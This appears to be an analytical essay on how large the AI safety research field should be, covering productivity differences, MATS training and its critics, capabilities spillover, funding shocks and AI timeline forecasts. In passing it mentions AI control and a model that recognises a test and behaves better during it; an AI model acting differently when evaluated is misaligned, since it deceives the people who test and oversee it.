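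Prediction can work better than this, as it does in mathematics. Daniel and Todd cite a study of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations later in life, so a 20-point lead corresponded to about 2.4 times as many. Gold medallists were also around a hundred times as likely to win a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from one of the ten best departments. This is good evidence that early tests can find exceptional people, at least in a subject where the test closely resembles the work.

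Experts can also sometimes predict which projects will succeed. A Canadian programme rated inventions for their commercial prospects, and 55% of those with the highest rating succeeded, compared with none of those with the lowest. These experts soon learn which inventions sell, which helps them improve their judgement. Safety researchers get much less feedback, because nobody can yet test whether an alignment method works on a system far more intelligent than people.

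Daniel and Todd think that predictions for complex work such as research are probably heavy-tailed too, but they say this rests more on their general impressions than on the studies they found. Doing the review made them slightly less confident. In 80,000 Hours' summary of the findings, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd wrote that people often underestimate how much differences in performance matter, but that these differences are also "often oversold".

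How much a funder should pay depends partly on how accurately it can identify exceptional researchers. According to the blog post, Shockley noticed that the best researchers produced around ten times as much as the average but earned perhaps only 50 to 100% more, which makes them a bargain. Suppose a funder offers double pay to everyone who looks exceptional. If one in five of them really is ten times as productive and the others are average, the funder gets the output of 14 average researchers for the price of ten. If only one in nine is, the funder gets the same output for its money as it would by hiring average researchers at ordinary salaries, and if the share is lower still, it gets less.

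### The case for quality in alignment

Some alignment researchers think their field is more unequal than any of these distributions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that funders could not get great alignment work by paying millions of dollars to acknowledged geniuses from other subjects. Such people mostly made their names in fields where they could quickly learn whether an answer was right, and they might do much worse without that feedback. He thought they probably wouldn't see where the real difficulties lay, and that neither they nor the funders could tell good work from bad.

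He suggested a different test of the ability to do the core work, which was whether someone could have written his list of the problems without having read it. On this view, most of the field's output contributes nothing to the central problem, so adding more people like its current members would not help.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in December 2024 by a different argument. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. According to Wentworth, most researchers who try the hard problems get stuck and move to easier ones where they can show results, and newcomers then learn from them to see the easier problems as the whole of alignment research. He thought that progress on the hard problems required roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and a willingness to stay with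 a problem after the first few approaches failed.

Shockley's hurdles show how a few exceptional researchers could matter more than numbers. The factors are multiplied together, so if a researcher picks a problem whose solution would not make powerful AI any safer, the first factor is close to zero and no amount of skill at the others makes up for it. A hundred people who pick such problems still contribute almost nothing. The argument is consistent with Soares's view that the most important conceptual work is hard to divide.

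The weak point is the evidence that the first factor is close to zero for most of the field. Yudkowsky and Wentworth rely on their own judgement of which problems matter, and many researchers in interpretability or AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it might be working against its developers) think their work is relevant to the danger. Citation counts cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the most cited work is useful.

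### The case for more attempts

Ryan Kidd, who helps lead the MATS training programme for safety researchers, draws the opposite practical conclusion. He doesn't accept that ideas are scarce, since he sees several research agendas that could absorb many more people, including AI control and interpretability. But he argues that if the field does lack ideas, funders should back many attempts and expect only a few to succeed. They could offer prizes for new ideas, run programmes that help people develop their own agendas, and pay for approaches that few others are trying. He adds that most clever people work outside AI safety, so the field needs outreach and growth to find those who might start something new.

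Heavy tails make his argument stronger. If newcomers resemble the current members and output follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the best person in a field of 3,000 will typically be about 2.9 times as productive as the best in a field of 600. With thinner tails, at α = 3, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

Suppose one newcomer in 1,000 could make real progress on the core problem, and nobody can tell in advance which one. A field that adds 600 newcomers has a 45% chance of including at least one such person, and a field that adds 3,000 has a 95% chance. If a selection method could raise the odds to one in 100, a field would need only 300 newcomers for the same 95% chance. Better selection can therefore substitute for numbers, and the two sides disagree mainly about how well anyone can select. Someone who believes that a few exceptional researchers make most of the progress can still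 want a large field if they doubt that anyone can identify those people in advance.

Yudkowsky doubts that prizes, degrees and success in other fields are good signs of talent. If he is right, a funder who favours quality over numbers has to find the few who matter by trusting a small number of judges or giving many people a chance. His own test is no longer reliable either, because the list of problems is public. Wentworth's criterion is easier to use, since a person's record shows whether they have the technical skill of a physics postdoc. But many thousands of people have that skill, and a funder can't tell which of them are willing to stay with a hard problem until they have worked on one for some time.

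The calculation with random newcomers is probably too optimistic, though. People well suited to alignment may be more likely to have found it already, so the next 2,400 recruits might include fewer of them. Cotton-Barratt cites a square-root pattern for young fields, in which a field that grows fivefold gets only 2.2 times as many first-rate contributors. Besides a salary, a new researcher with an unusual idea may need several years and some attention from experienced people before anyone can tell whether the idea is any good. Kidd's critics also worry that a large intake would lower the field's standards.

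### Work that needs insight and work that needs hours

Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Everyone can use a published idea, so one person who finds the right way to think about a problem can contribute more than any number who don't. Many other tasks take a certain number of hours for each model or user, so even the best person can do only so many of them.

Running evaluations belongs mostly to the second group. In the invented example at the start, a law required tests of 15 models a year at four researcher-years each, which took 60 people. If testers differ as much as workers in medium-skilled jobs do, someone at the 99th percentile works 1.7 times as fast as the median. A team of only such people would still need about 35 members. Hiring six of them in place of six typical testers would reduce the staff from 60 to about 56.

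Exceptional people can matter more in deciding what to test than in routine testing. A researcher who discovers that a model can recognise a test and behave better during it may change how every laboratory runs its evaluations. An engineer who automates a test that used to take a month does the work of many testers, and Daniel and Todd list programmers' output among their examples of heavy-tailed performance. As more routine work is automated, the remaining evaluation jobs are likely to depend more on judgement, and the differences in performance between the people who do them will probably grow.

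Exceptional researchers and a large workforce can also depend on each other. A researcher with several good ideas but no staff can test only one or two of them, and a team of capable experimenters may run out of worthwhile things to try. Similarly, if one good research manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more researchers than it could otherwise supervise, part of those researchers' output is due to the manager, who may never appear as an author on their papers.

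Safety organisations have mostly looked for skilled experimenters and, as they grew, for managers. Few have advertised for people to supply new research agendas, but that doesn't show that the field has enough such people. A small organisation usually forms around its founder's idea and has no vacancy for someone with a different one, and people with their own agenda tend to start a new organisation.

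### What is known about safety researchers

Nobody appears to have published data on how many papers each AI safety researcher has written. *Whose Safety?* counts papers only by topic and venue, and McAleese counts people by organisation. Someone could work out the number per author from the 2,182 safety papers in the *Whose Safety?* dataset. If Lotka's original rule holds, about 61% of the authors will have written only one of those papers.

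Long author lists would complicate the count. If a paper has 20 authors, giving each of them full credit overstates the field's output, while giving each a twentieth understates the contribution of the person who had the idea. The count would also miss work that AI companies don't publish, and the reports and forum posts in which safety researchers publish some of their conceptual work. That would leave out much of what Yudkowsky and Wentworth consider important, including most of their own writing.

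A better measure would start from results that other researchers later relied on, such as a method several laboratories adopted, and record who produced each one and what a funder could have known about those researchers when they joined the field. If most of them already had unusual records, more selective funding would look sensible. If they looked much like everyone else who joined in the same year, that would support Kidd's case for giving more people a try.

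## Whether the field can grow too fast

Kidd's case for giving more people a try assumes that a newcomer who achieves nothing costs little more than a salary. Critics of rapid growth think newcomers can also slow down the people around them or end up doing harm. In May 2023 Kidd's training programme, MATS, answered three such criticisms in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*: that training programmes produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, that some of these people go on to advance AI capabilities, and that naive or overly deferential newcomers weaken the field's thinking. Others fear that a growing field will drift towards easy problems, or that the funding for rapid growth will run out.

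### Too few people to teach

Suppose a field grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves. T years ago its headcount was today's figure divided by (1 + g)^T, and all of those people are still there. Everyone else has joined since, so the share with less than T years' experience is

1 − (1 + g)^(−T)

If the field grows 25% a year, 36% of its researchers have less than two years' experience. If it grows 78% a year, which would multiply it by 100 in eight years, the share is 68%. If it doubles every year, the share is 75%.

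Attrition raises these figures, because the field must hire more people to grow at the same rate, and some of those who leave are experienced. If a fraction a of researchers leaves every year, regardless of experience, the share becomes 1 − ((1 − a) ÷ (1 + g))^T. The effect is smaller if recent arrivals are the most likely to leave. Hiring experienced researchers from other fields reduces the number who need teaching.

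| Annual growth | Under two years' experience, nobody leaves | Same, 10% leave each year | Needing teaching, if 10% leave and one recruit in five arrives experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36% | 48% | 39% |
| 78% | 68% | 74% | 60% |
| 100% | 75% | 80% | 64% |

The last column is optimistic because a senior biologist can teach experimental design on the first day but still has to learn which safety problems matter. One in five may also be too high. In the summer of 2024, 12 of the 90 MATS participants had finished a doctorate, according to Ryan Kidd's collected forum comments (*All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*).

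Not every experienced person supervises newcomers. If a quarter do, and each can take on four newcomers, the field has room for one newcomer per experienced person. If nobody leaves, it can grow by at most 41% a year. If each supervisor can take on six, the limit rises to 58%. These capacities are invented for illustration. For a given capacity, the limit is the same whether the field has 600 people or 60,000.

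MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that technical organisations have too few senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. A few larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get approval to hire. These findings are impressions from interviews, and nobody seems to have measured how many juniors a safety researcher can supervise well.

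Applications to MATS suggest that people willing to mentor are not scarce. Kidd (2025) reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications from would-be mentors are growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for would-be fellows. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Many of those it turned away are presumably not the senior people employers have in mind.

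*There should be more AI safety orgs*, whose author had recently founded one, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb the available talent. But new organisations help only if they have people who can supervise. One experienced researcher who commented on Kidd's post struggled to think of a safety organisation that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. New organisations may therefore compete with existing ones for experienced supervisors, who are already in short supply.

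### Whether standards fall

Kidd summarizes in one sentence an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" because it would dilute the quality of the field. He admits that he doesn't really understand the concern. Several commenters on his post explained how dilution might work.

One of them compared it to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period after 1993, when newcomers began arriving all year instead of mainly at the start of the university year. In a field that grows slowly, new people have time to absorb what existing members know and pass it on to the next arrivals. Above some rate of growth, they mostly learn from each other. The same commenter added that people need good peers to develop, so weaker local groups would produce weaker applicants for the selective programmes. The commenter also suggested that a high density of talent may attract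 the best people more than a large field does.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks that people whom a field attracts and then rejects become its adversaries. This happens because they feel they deserve money and jobs they are not getting. They learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes every test and reference less informative. In the worst case, organised groups try to lower the field's standards to get in. He compares this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

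Kidd replies that later stages of selection can maintain standards. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers can be strict about whom they fund, and second-stage programmes such as MATS and ARENA (which trains people in machine-learning skills) can be strict about whom they admit. Forums can moderate posts more tightly or change how much readers' votes affect what others see. As a last resort, funders can slow the field's growth by giving less money. Kidd also doubts that average quality would have to fall, since most clever people work outside AI safety and, until recently, academics found the field hard to understand. Even if it did fall, he expects a larger field to achieve more in total. He points out that, after the memo, leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

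The claim about total output holds easily if newcomers don't affect anyone else's work. Suppose 600 researchers produce one unit each and 1,200 newcomers produce 0.4 each. The average falls from 1 to 0.6, but the total rises from 600 to 1,080. The newcomers would have to reduce the original researchers' output by four-fifths to cancel the gain. But someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that most of the field's work contributes nothing to the central problem would assume newcomers produce much less. If each produces only 0.05, together they add 60 units, and a 10% drop in the original researchers' output would cancel that gain.

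Some anecdotal evidence supports such a loss. One critic of rapid growth wrote that leading researchers often complained in interviews that their research environment had got worse as people with less background filled their social circles. Strict selection also takes up experienced people's time, since they have to read the applications. Grantmakers and training programmes can apply their standards only to people who need their support, and most safety papers now come from people with no traceable link to a safety organisation or funder.

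#### The dispute over MATS

Kidd and Habryka disagree about whether the quality of MATS participants has fallen. Habryka thinks the median participant has got worse with each of the last few cohorts, and that at the end of the programme half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd says that MATS has raised its standard with every programme. It admitted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a programming test have improved.

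Habryka points out that the falling admission rate could also reflect more people trying to game the selection. He also suspects that ratings are rising because MATS has recruited more mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill. Kidd largely agrees about the mentors but considers the change an improvement. Much of the dispute is therefore about which qualities the field needs.

Someone who attended both the fourth and the eighth cohorts thought quality had declined slightly. The earlier cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. In a poll at the eighth, a significant minority said they had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book, which suggests that more of them took the danger seriously than Habryka believes. The attendee attributed the decline to early cohorts having drawn on people who had been interested in safety for years, most of whom have now been through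 the programme. If so, slower growth would have delayed the decline but not prevented it.

Kidd suggests comparing the later careers of people from several programmes. SPAR, a part-time remote programme, accepted about 300 people in a recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. He would bet that SPAR participants have less impact on average than MATS participants, but the two programmes differ in so many ways that it would be hard to tell how much of any difference came from selection.

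### Drifting towards easy problems

Rapid growth could also narrow the range of problems that people work on. A beginner with a three-month fellowship and a busy mentor needs a project that produces visible results in that time, because such results help in getting the next job. If most people in a field are beginners, much of its work will be short projects like this, and those who do well at them will train the next intake.

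A MATS mentor who commented on Kidd's post said that a large majority of the projects at a recent poster session seemed shallow to him. He wrote that mentors may want participants to spend the time thinking, but participants gain more from a project that others can easily judge. For his latest group, he picked people who would be happy to think for the whole period without producing anything.

A contributor to *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, a forum thread, looked for the same drift in the list of mentors. An early MATS cohort had six mentors who worked on the theory of agency, the study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. By the contributor's count, only two of the five mentors in the latest agency track work on the theory, although the programme now has more mentors in total. Another critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all of its mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment.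 Kidd replied that this referred to two people, which the critic confirmed, and that a committee of experts had informed the decision.

The drift coincided with growth, but employers may have caused it, since they mostly look for skilled experimenters. A small programme that trained people for the same employers would face the same pressure. Most of the technical organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect their needs to change within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments and people who can invent new lines of research become more valuable.

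Growth might even widen the range of research agendas. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the field should pursue many agendas at once, chosen so that they would not all fail for the same reason. He expects the field to rely less on a few popular agendas as it grows, provided that programmes deliberately choose some mentors for diversity, as MATS does. Published work offers little evidence of this so far, because safety papers are still concentrated on a few topics.

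### From safety training to capabilities work

People who learn machine learning in order to work on safety can use the same skills to make AI more capable. A commenter on Kidd's post helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The participant he most clearly influenced had no previous plans to work on AI safety but decided to do so, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

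In its 2023 post, MATS replied that most of its participants would have worked in AI anyway. Only 10% were undergraduates, and the median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also tries to discourage applicants who are not motivated by safety. It pays much less than an industry internship, and its application form requires serious thought about AI risk.

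#### How much spillover would be acceptable

The MATS post estimated that one more median participant working on safety offsets the harm from five to ten more median capabilities researchers. Its reasons were that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which don't bring dangerous AI closer, and that the safety field has more easy discoveries left to make. On this estimate, a programme could send five people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety without doing net harm.

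Participants in a forum discussion about recruitment estimated the same trade-off. One thought recruitment would still be beneficial if it produced a fairly high ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, perhaps more than 10 to 1, and guessed that it actually produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. Another doubted that the real ratio was that good, having met people who went through these programmes and took capabilities jobs because they could not or would not find safety ones. A third proposed that recruitment should not worsen the existing ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, which he put at roughly 20 to 1. A member of the MATS team later put the break-even point at about 100 to 1, but allowed that 10 to 1 was reasonable.

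The simple rule, that a programme is beneficial if it improves the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers, is too lenient. Suppose a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 900 to the first group and 100 to the second. The ratio improves from 10 to 1 to about 9.9 to 1. But the programme has sent nine people into capabilities for each one in safety, and whether that is beneficial depends on what each of them does.

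#### Where MATS alumni work

The available data all come from MATS.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alumni survey: working on alignment or control | 49% |
| Alumni survey: independent alignment research | 29% |
| Alumni survey: working on capabilities | 1.4% |
| MATS's longer-term career records: safety jobs to capabilities jobs | 8 to 1 |
| Kidd's estimate: capabilities work at leading AI companies | about 2% of alumni |

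MATS first published the third figure as 7%. Kidd explained that the error came from including people outside the scope of the survey. Adding two of them back would make the result 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, so the corrected 1.4% is one person out of 72. The career records look much less favourable than the survey, perhaps because they include people who did not answer it. They are compatible with Kidd's 2% if most of the alumni in capabilities work outside the leading companies.

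With eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, MATS would do net harm only if the average alumnus in capabilities did more than eight times as much harm as the average one in safety did good. MATS estimates that the harm is a fifth to a tenth as large as the good.

The critics mostly object to what MATS counts as safety. About 80% of alumni work on safety, including the 22% of alumni who do so at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks much of the safety work inside AI companies has achieved little and has led their staff to understate the danger. The 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities work implies that another 10% of alumni work directly on capabilities. If all of the 22% were counted as capabilities too, the ratio would fall to about 1.8 to 1.

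Averages can also hide rare events that outweigh everything else. One forum participant noted that people worried about AI risk helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If recruitment gets the blame for these companies, it has probably done more harm than good so far. Another participant replied that recruitment should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Surveys of a few dozen alumni can't resolve this, since a single alumnus might found the next such company.

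### When funding stops growing

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Growth then almost stopped, and inflation began to erode the budget. Universities had meanwhile built laboratories and hired scientists who depended on grants, so applications kept rising. NIH funded about 30% of applications for research projects in 2003 and about 20% in 2006.

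Part of this squeeze arises because grants last several years. A budget that doubles in five years grows by about 15% a year. Suppose every grant lasts four years. While the budget grows, the agency can spend both the annual increase and the money from expiring grants on new awards. Once growth stops, it has only the money from expiring grants, which were awarded four years earlier, when the budget was much smaller. The number of new grants falls by about 34% in a single year, even though the budget stays the same.

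Young scientists who began a doctorate during the boom were looking for their first permanent posts after it had ended, in competition with established researchers who were also short of money. In a 2009 study, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it had caused serious problems, particularly for younger researchers. The boom was not the only cause, because the average age at which scientists won their first major NIH grant had been rising since about 1980.

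A similar stop in AI safety would mainly affect people who had just finished training. For example, a field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year while 5% leave would hire 300 people in a year and reach 1,250. If funding then froze, the only openings the next year would come from the 5% who leave, about 63 jobs. If training programmes had prepared another 300 people, nearly 240 of them would not find jobs in the field. If the field had been growing by 10%, hiring would have fallen from 150 to 55, leaving 95 people without jobs.

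The field has had one minor shock of this kind. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka's organisation spent far more in 2022 than in earlier years. Some of the money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. MATS then cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 in 2023, and to $30 for the following winter. Kidd says that the first cut let MATS support more people, and that it made the second after 85% of surveyed alumni said they would accept the lower rate. This suggests that MATS spread a tighter budget across its trainees, but there is no sign that a whole cohort lost its prospects.

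Newly trained researchers could also struggle to find jobs even if funding continues. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect that AI will do more of the technical execution within two to five years, so they will need fewer junior staff for it. Programmes that train people mainly to run experiments could therefore produce many graduates just as demand for them falls.

MATS's main answer to the job shortage is that some alumni create new jobs. By May 2023, three alumni had started teams or organisations that hired other researchers, and Kidd now estimates that about 10% of alumni have founded something. This helps in normal times, but new organisations often depend on the same few funders as existing ones. Kidd's last resort against dilution is to slow the field's growth by giving out less money, but if funders did this suddenly, it would leave recent trainees without jobs.

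### Speed and final size

If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 25% a year for ten years ends up 9.3 times as large, and people with under two years' experience never make up more than 36% of it. A field that doubles every year reaches the same size in a little over three years, but 75% of its people are newcomers. Slower growth therefore reduces the shortage of teachers and the loss of shared understanding. It also reduces the number of people who would lose their jobs if funding stopped.

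The pressure from rejected applicants depends more on how many people want to join the field, and that number is likely to rise with the field's size and prestige. Crowding in publications, which Chu and Evans found in large fields, also comes with size, so slower growth would only postpone both problems.

As more people are trained in safety, more of them end up in capabilities work. Their number rises faster if training programmes expand more quickly than safety jobs, because some of the people who can't find a safety job will take whatever AI work they can get. Researchers' drift towards easy problems depends mainly on what funders and employers reward, and it could happen even in a small field that was not growing.

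MATS accepts that growing the field quickly is a risk. It wrote in 2023 that slower, more careful research would be prudent if powerful AI were a long way off, but that its managers expected it fairly soon.

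## How the number changes when time is short

How fast the field should grow depends partly on how much time it has. Dividing the remaining work by the years left gives a headcount, but nobody knows how much work AI safety still requires, so planners have to assume an amount.

One convenient assumption is that the job is as big as whatever technical researchers would do in the next ten years at their present rate of growth. If the 600 in McAleese's count grow steadily by 21% a year, the researcher-years they complete in T years are

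600 × (1.21^T − 1) ÷ ln 1.21

where ln 1.21, about 0.19, is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Over ten years this gives about 18,000 researcher-years. Over three years it gives about 2,400, or 13% of that amount, because the field does half of its ten-year work in the last three years, when it is largest.

Completing all 18,000 person-years of work in three years would take 6,000 people from the first day, ten times the present number. This assumes that doubling the number of people doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1). If the rate grows with the square root of headcount (λ = 0.5), matching ten years of progress in three takes about 18,600 people. At λ = 0.75, it takes about 8,700.

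No field can hire thousands of researchers on its first day. AI safety would have to more than triple in size every year to complete the 18,000 researcher-years by growing steadily, and it would have about 22,000 people at the end of the three years. At λ = 0.5, it would have to grow 6.5-fold every year and would end with about 167,000 people, which is unrealistic.

The number of researchers needed depends just as much on the assumed amount of work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* implied that 40,000 to 90,000 person-years remain. Finishing that in three years would take 13,000 to 30,000 people even at λ = 1. A field growing 21% a year would need 14 to 18 years. If the serial steps that Soares describes take four years, no number of researchers could finish the work in three.

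### Growth goals and the supply of people

Kidd has discussed what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times as large in eight years. That would require growth of 33% to 78% a year. He reports that "deployed research talent" is growing by only 25% a year, which would make the field about six times as large in that time. He doesn't explain how he measured this, but his figure is close to the 21% that McAleese found.

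The table applies these rates to the 600 technical researchers.

| Annual growth | Researchers after 8 years | Researcher-years in the first 3 years | Researcher-years in all 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 2,800 | 2,400 | 11,300 |
| 25% | 3,600 | 2,600 | 13,300 |
| 33% (10 times) | 6,000 | 2,900 | 18,800 |
| 78% (100 times) | 60,000 | 4,800 | 103,000 |

Raising growth from 25% to 33% adds about 5,400 researcher-years over eight years but only 300 over the first three. Even 78% growth supplies little more than a quarter of the 18,000 researcher-years in three years. Kidd's goals therefore suit a planner who expects to have most of a decade. A planner who expects three years has to focus mainly on the people already in the field and those who could join within months.

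Plenty of people seem to want to join the field. Applications for MATS fellowships are growing slightly faster than the hundredfold goal requires. Estimates of how many people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026 range from about 2,000 to 2,500. The hundredfold goal requires fewer than 500 additional technical researchers in its first year, but about 26,000 by its eighth.

But the number of fellowship graduates overstates how much the field grows. It counts people twice if they attend two programmes, and it includes people who worked on safety before they enrolled. Some graduates return to a degree or take a job outside safety. The share who work on safety afterwards is probably lower for short or remote programmes than the 80% that MATS reports. Some who find safety jobs replace people who have left.

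The totals suggest that these deductions are large. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 graduates were net additions, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year, more than doubling McAleese's field of 1,100. Growth of 25% would add only 275 people to that field. Even if the field has 3,000 people, which is consistent with 80,000 Hours' "few thousand", growth of 25% would add only 750. Unless the field is growing much faster than Kidd thinks, most graduates must either have already been in it or not be staying in new jobs there.

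### When the deadline might fall

Forecasters disagree by more than twenty years about when AI will be able to do most intellectual work, and they define the event in different ways. The AI Futures Project, a research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones, including the "automated coder". This is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

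The group has since moved its forecasts earlier twice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made a slight change in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a large one in November. The November update forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

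Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain and covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

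The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

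That is a much higher standard than an automated coder, so mid-2028 and 2050 are dates for different events. But the definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project thinks its white-collar milestone, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, may well arrive more than a decade before the institute's 25% date.

The recent record supports the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to doubt the 2050 forecast, though errors over 18 months are limited evidence about a forecast spanning several decades. The institute's panel also answered before METR's estimate appeared.

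Some evidence suggests that timelines are longer. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. According to Naam, internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that timelines have shortened, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

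Individual forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier ones in 2026. Lifland's median date for automating a superhuman researcher's work moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision. A two-year training programme cannot be redesigned around every such change.

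Safety researchers need methods they can trust before a company hands its AI research over to AI. That deadline doesn't exactly match any of these milestones, and it could come well before AI can do every office job. An automated coder might arrive even earlier and speed up safety work as well as capabilities work.

### Training people who would be ready too late

A short deadline raises the number of researchers a planner wants now, from 600 to 6,000 in the first example. It also makes training new people, the usual way to get more researchers, less valuable. Someone who needs two years of training before doing useful research contributes eight researcher-years if the deadline is ten years away, one if it is three years away, and none if it is two years away.

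To account for supervision, assume that each trainee takes up a fifth of an experienced researcher's time, or 0.4 researcher-years over the two years of training, and produces nothing useful until they finish. Each trainee's net contribution is then 7.6 researcher-years with ten years left and 0.6 with three. Anyone who starts less than 2.4 years before the deadline takes up more researcher time than they contribute.

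The effect is clearer in a programme that admits 300 people at the start of each year. With three years left, only the first intake finishes in time to do research, and it produces 300 researcher-years of work. Supervising all three intakes also takes 300 researcher-years, so the programme adds nothing overall. With ten years left, the same programme produces 10,800 researcher-years of work and requires 1,140 researcher-years of supervision.

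Short timelines therefore suggest both that the field should expand as fast as possible, because it has too few people, and that it should stop training and put its experienced people back to work. Expansion is reasonable for recruits who can contribute quickly, and stopping training is reasonable when recruits would need years of it. An experienced engineer who can contribute after three months does 2.75 researcher-years of work before a three-year deadline, nearly three times as much as someone who trains for two years first. The field would still have to find thousands of such engineers.

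The result also depends heavily on the two-year lag, which is only an assumption. Many fellows already know machine learning and do some useful work during a programme that lasts a few months. If the lag were one year, the programme with a three-year deadline would produce 900 researcher-years and use 180 for supervision, a net gain of 720 instead of zero. A planner who expects a short deadline should therefore focus more on shortening training, or on choosing people who need little of it, than on enlarging the intake.

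### Planning for several dates

Since nobody knows the deadline, a planner can assign probabilities to several dates and see how each plan does on all of them. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project published a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance of a date after January 2035, which a plan built around 2030 would ignore.

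The probabilities in the next example are invented. The last two columns show how many people would have to work from the first day to match the ten years of progress assumed earlier.

| Deadline | Probability | People, λ = 1 | People, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 6,000 | 18,600 |
| 6 years | 30% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 15 years | 30% | 1,200 | 750 |

At λ = 1, a planner who used the average deadline of 7.5 years would hire 2,400 people. They would finish on time only if the deadline were 15 years away, so the plan has a 30% chance of success. Hiring 3,000 people raises this to 60%, and hiring 6,000 covers all three dates. At λ = 0.5, covering all three dates takes nearly 14,000 more people than covering only the later two. A planner might reasonably decide that this is impossible and look for other ways to reduce the risk in the three-year case.

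Probabilities can also help a funder choose between hiring and training. For example, the same budget might pay for 100 experienced researchers now or 200 beginners with the two-year lag. Once supervision is subtracted, the beginners contribute more only if the deadline is at least 4.8 years away.

| Deadline | Researcher-years from 100 experienced people | Net researcher-years from 200 beginners |
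|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 300 | 120 |
| 6 years | 600 | 720 |
| 15 years | 1,500 | 2,520 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 750 | 1,020 |

Training looks 36% better on average, but about three-quarters of its total comes from the 15-year case. By then the field will have done much more work, so each additional researcher-year will add less under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule. The earlier example of that rule assumed 10,000 researcher-years done so far and a gain of 10 percentage points for each doubling. If the field also keeps growing by 21% a year, hiring raises the chance by about 0.40 points and training by about 0.42, which is too close to decide between them.

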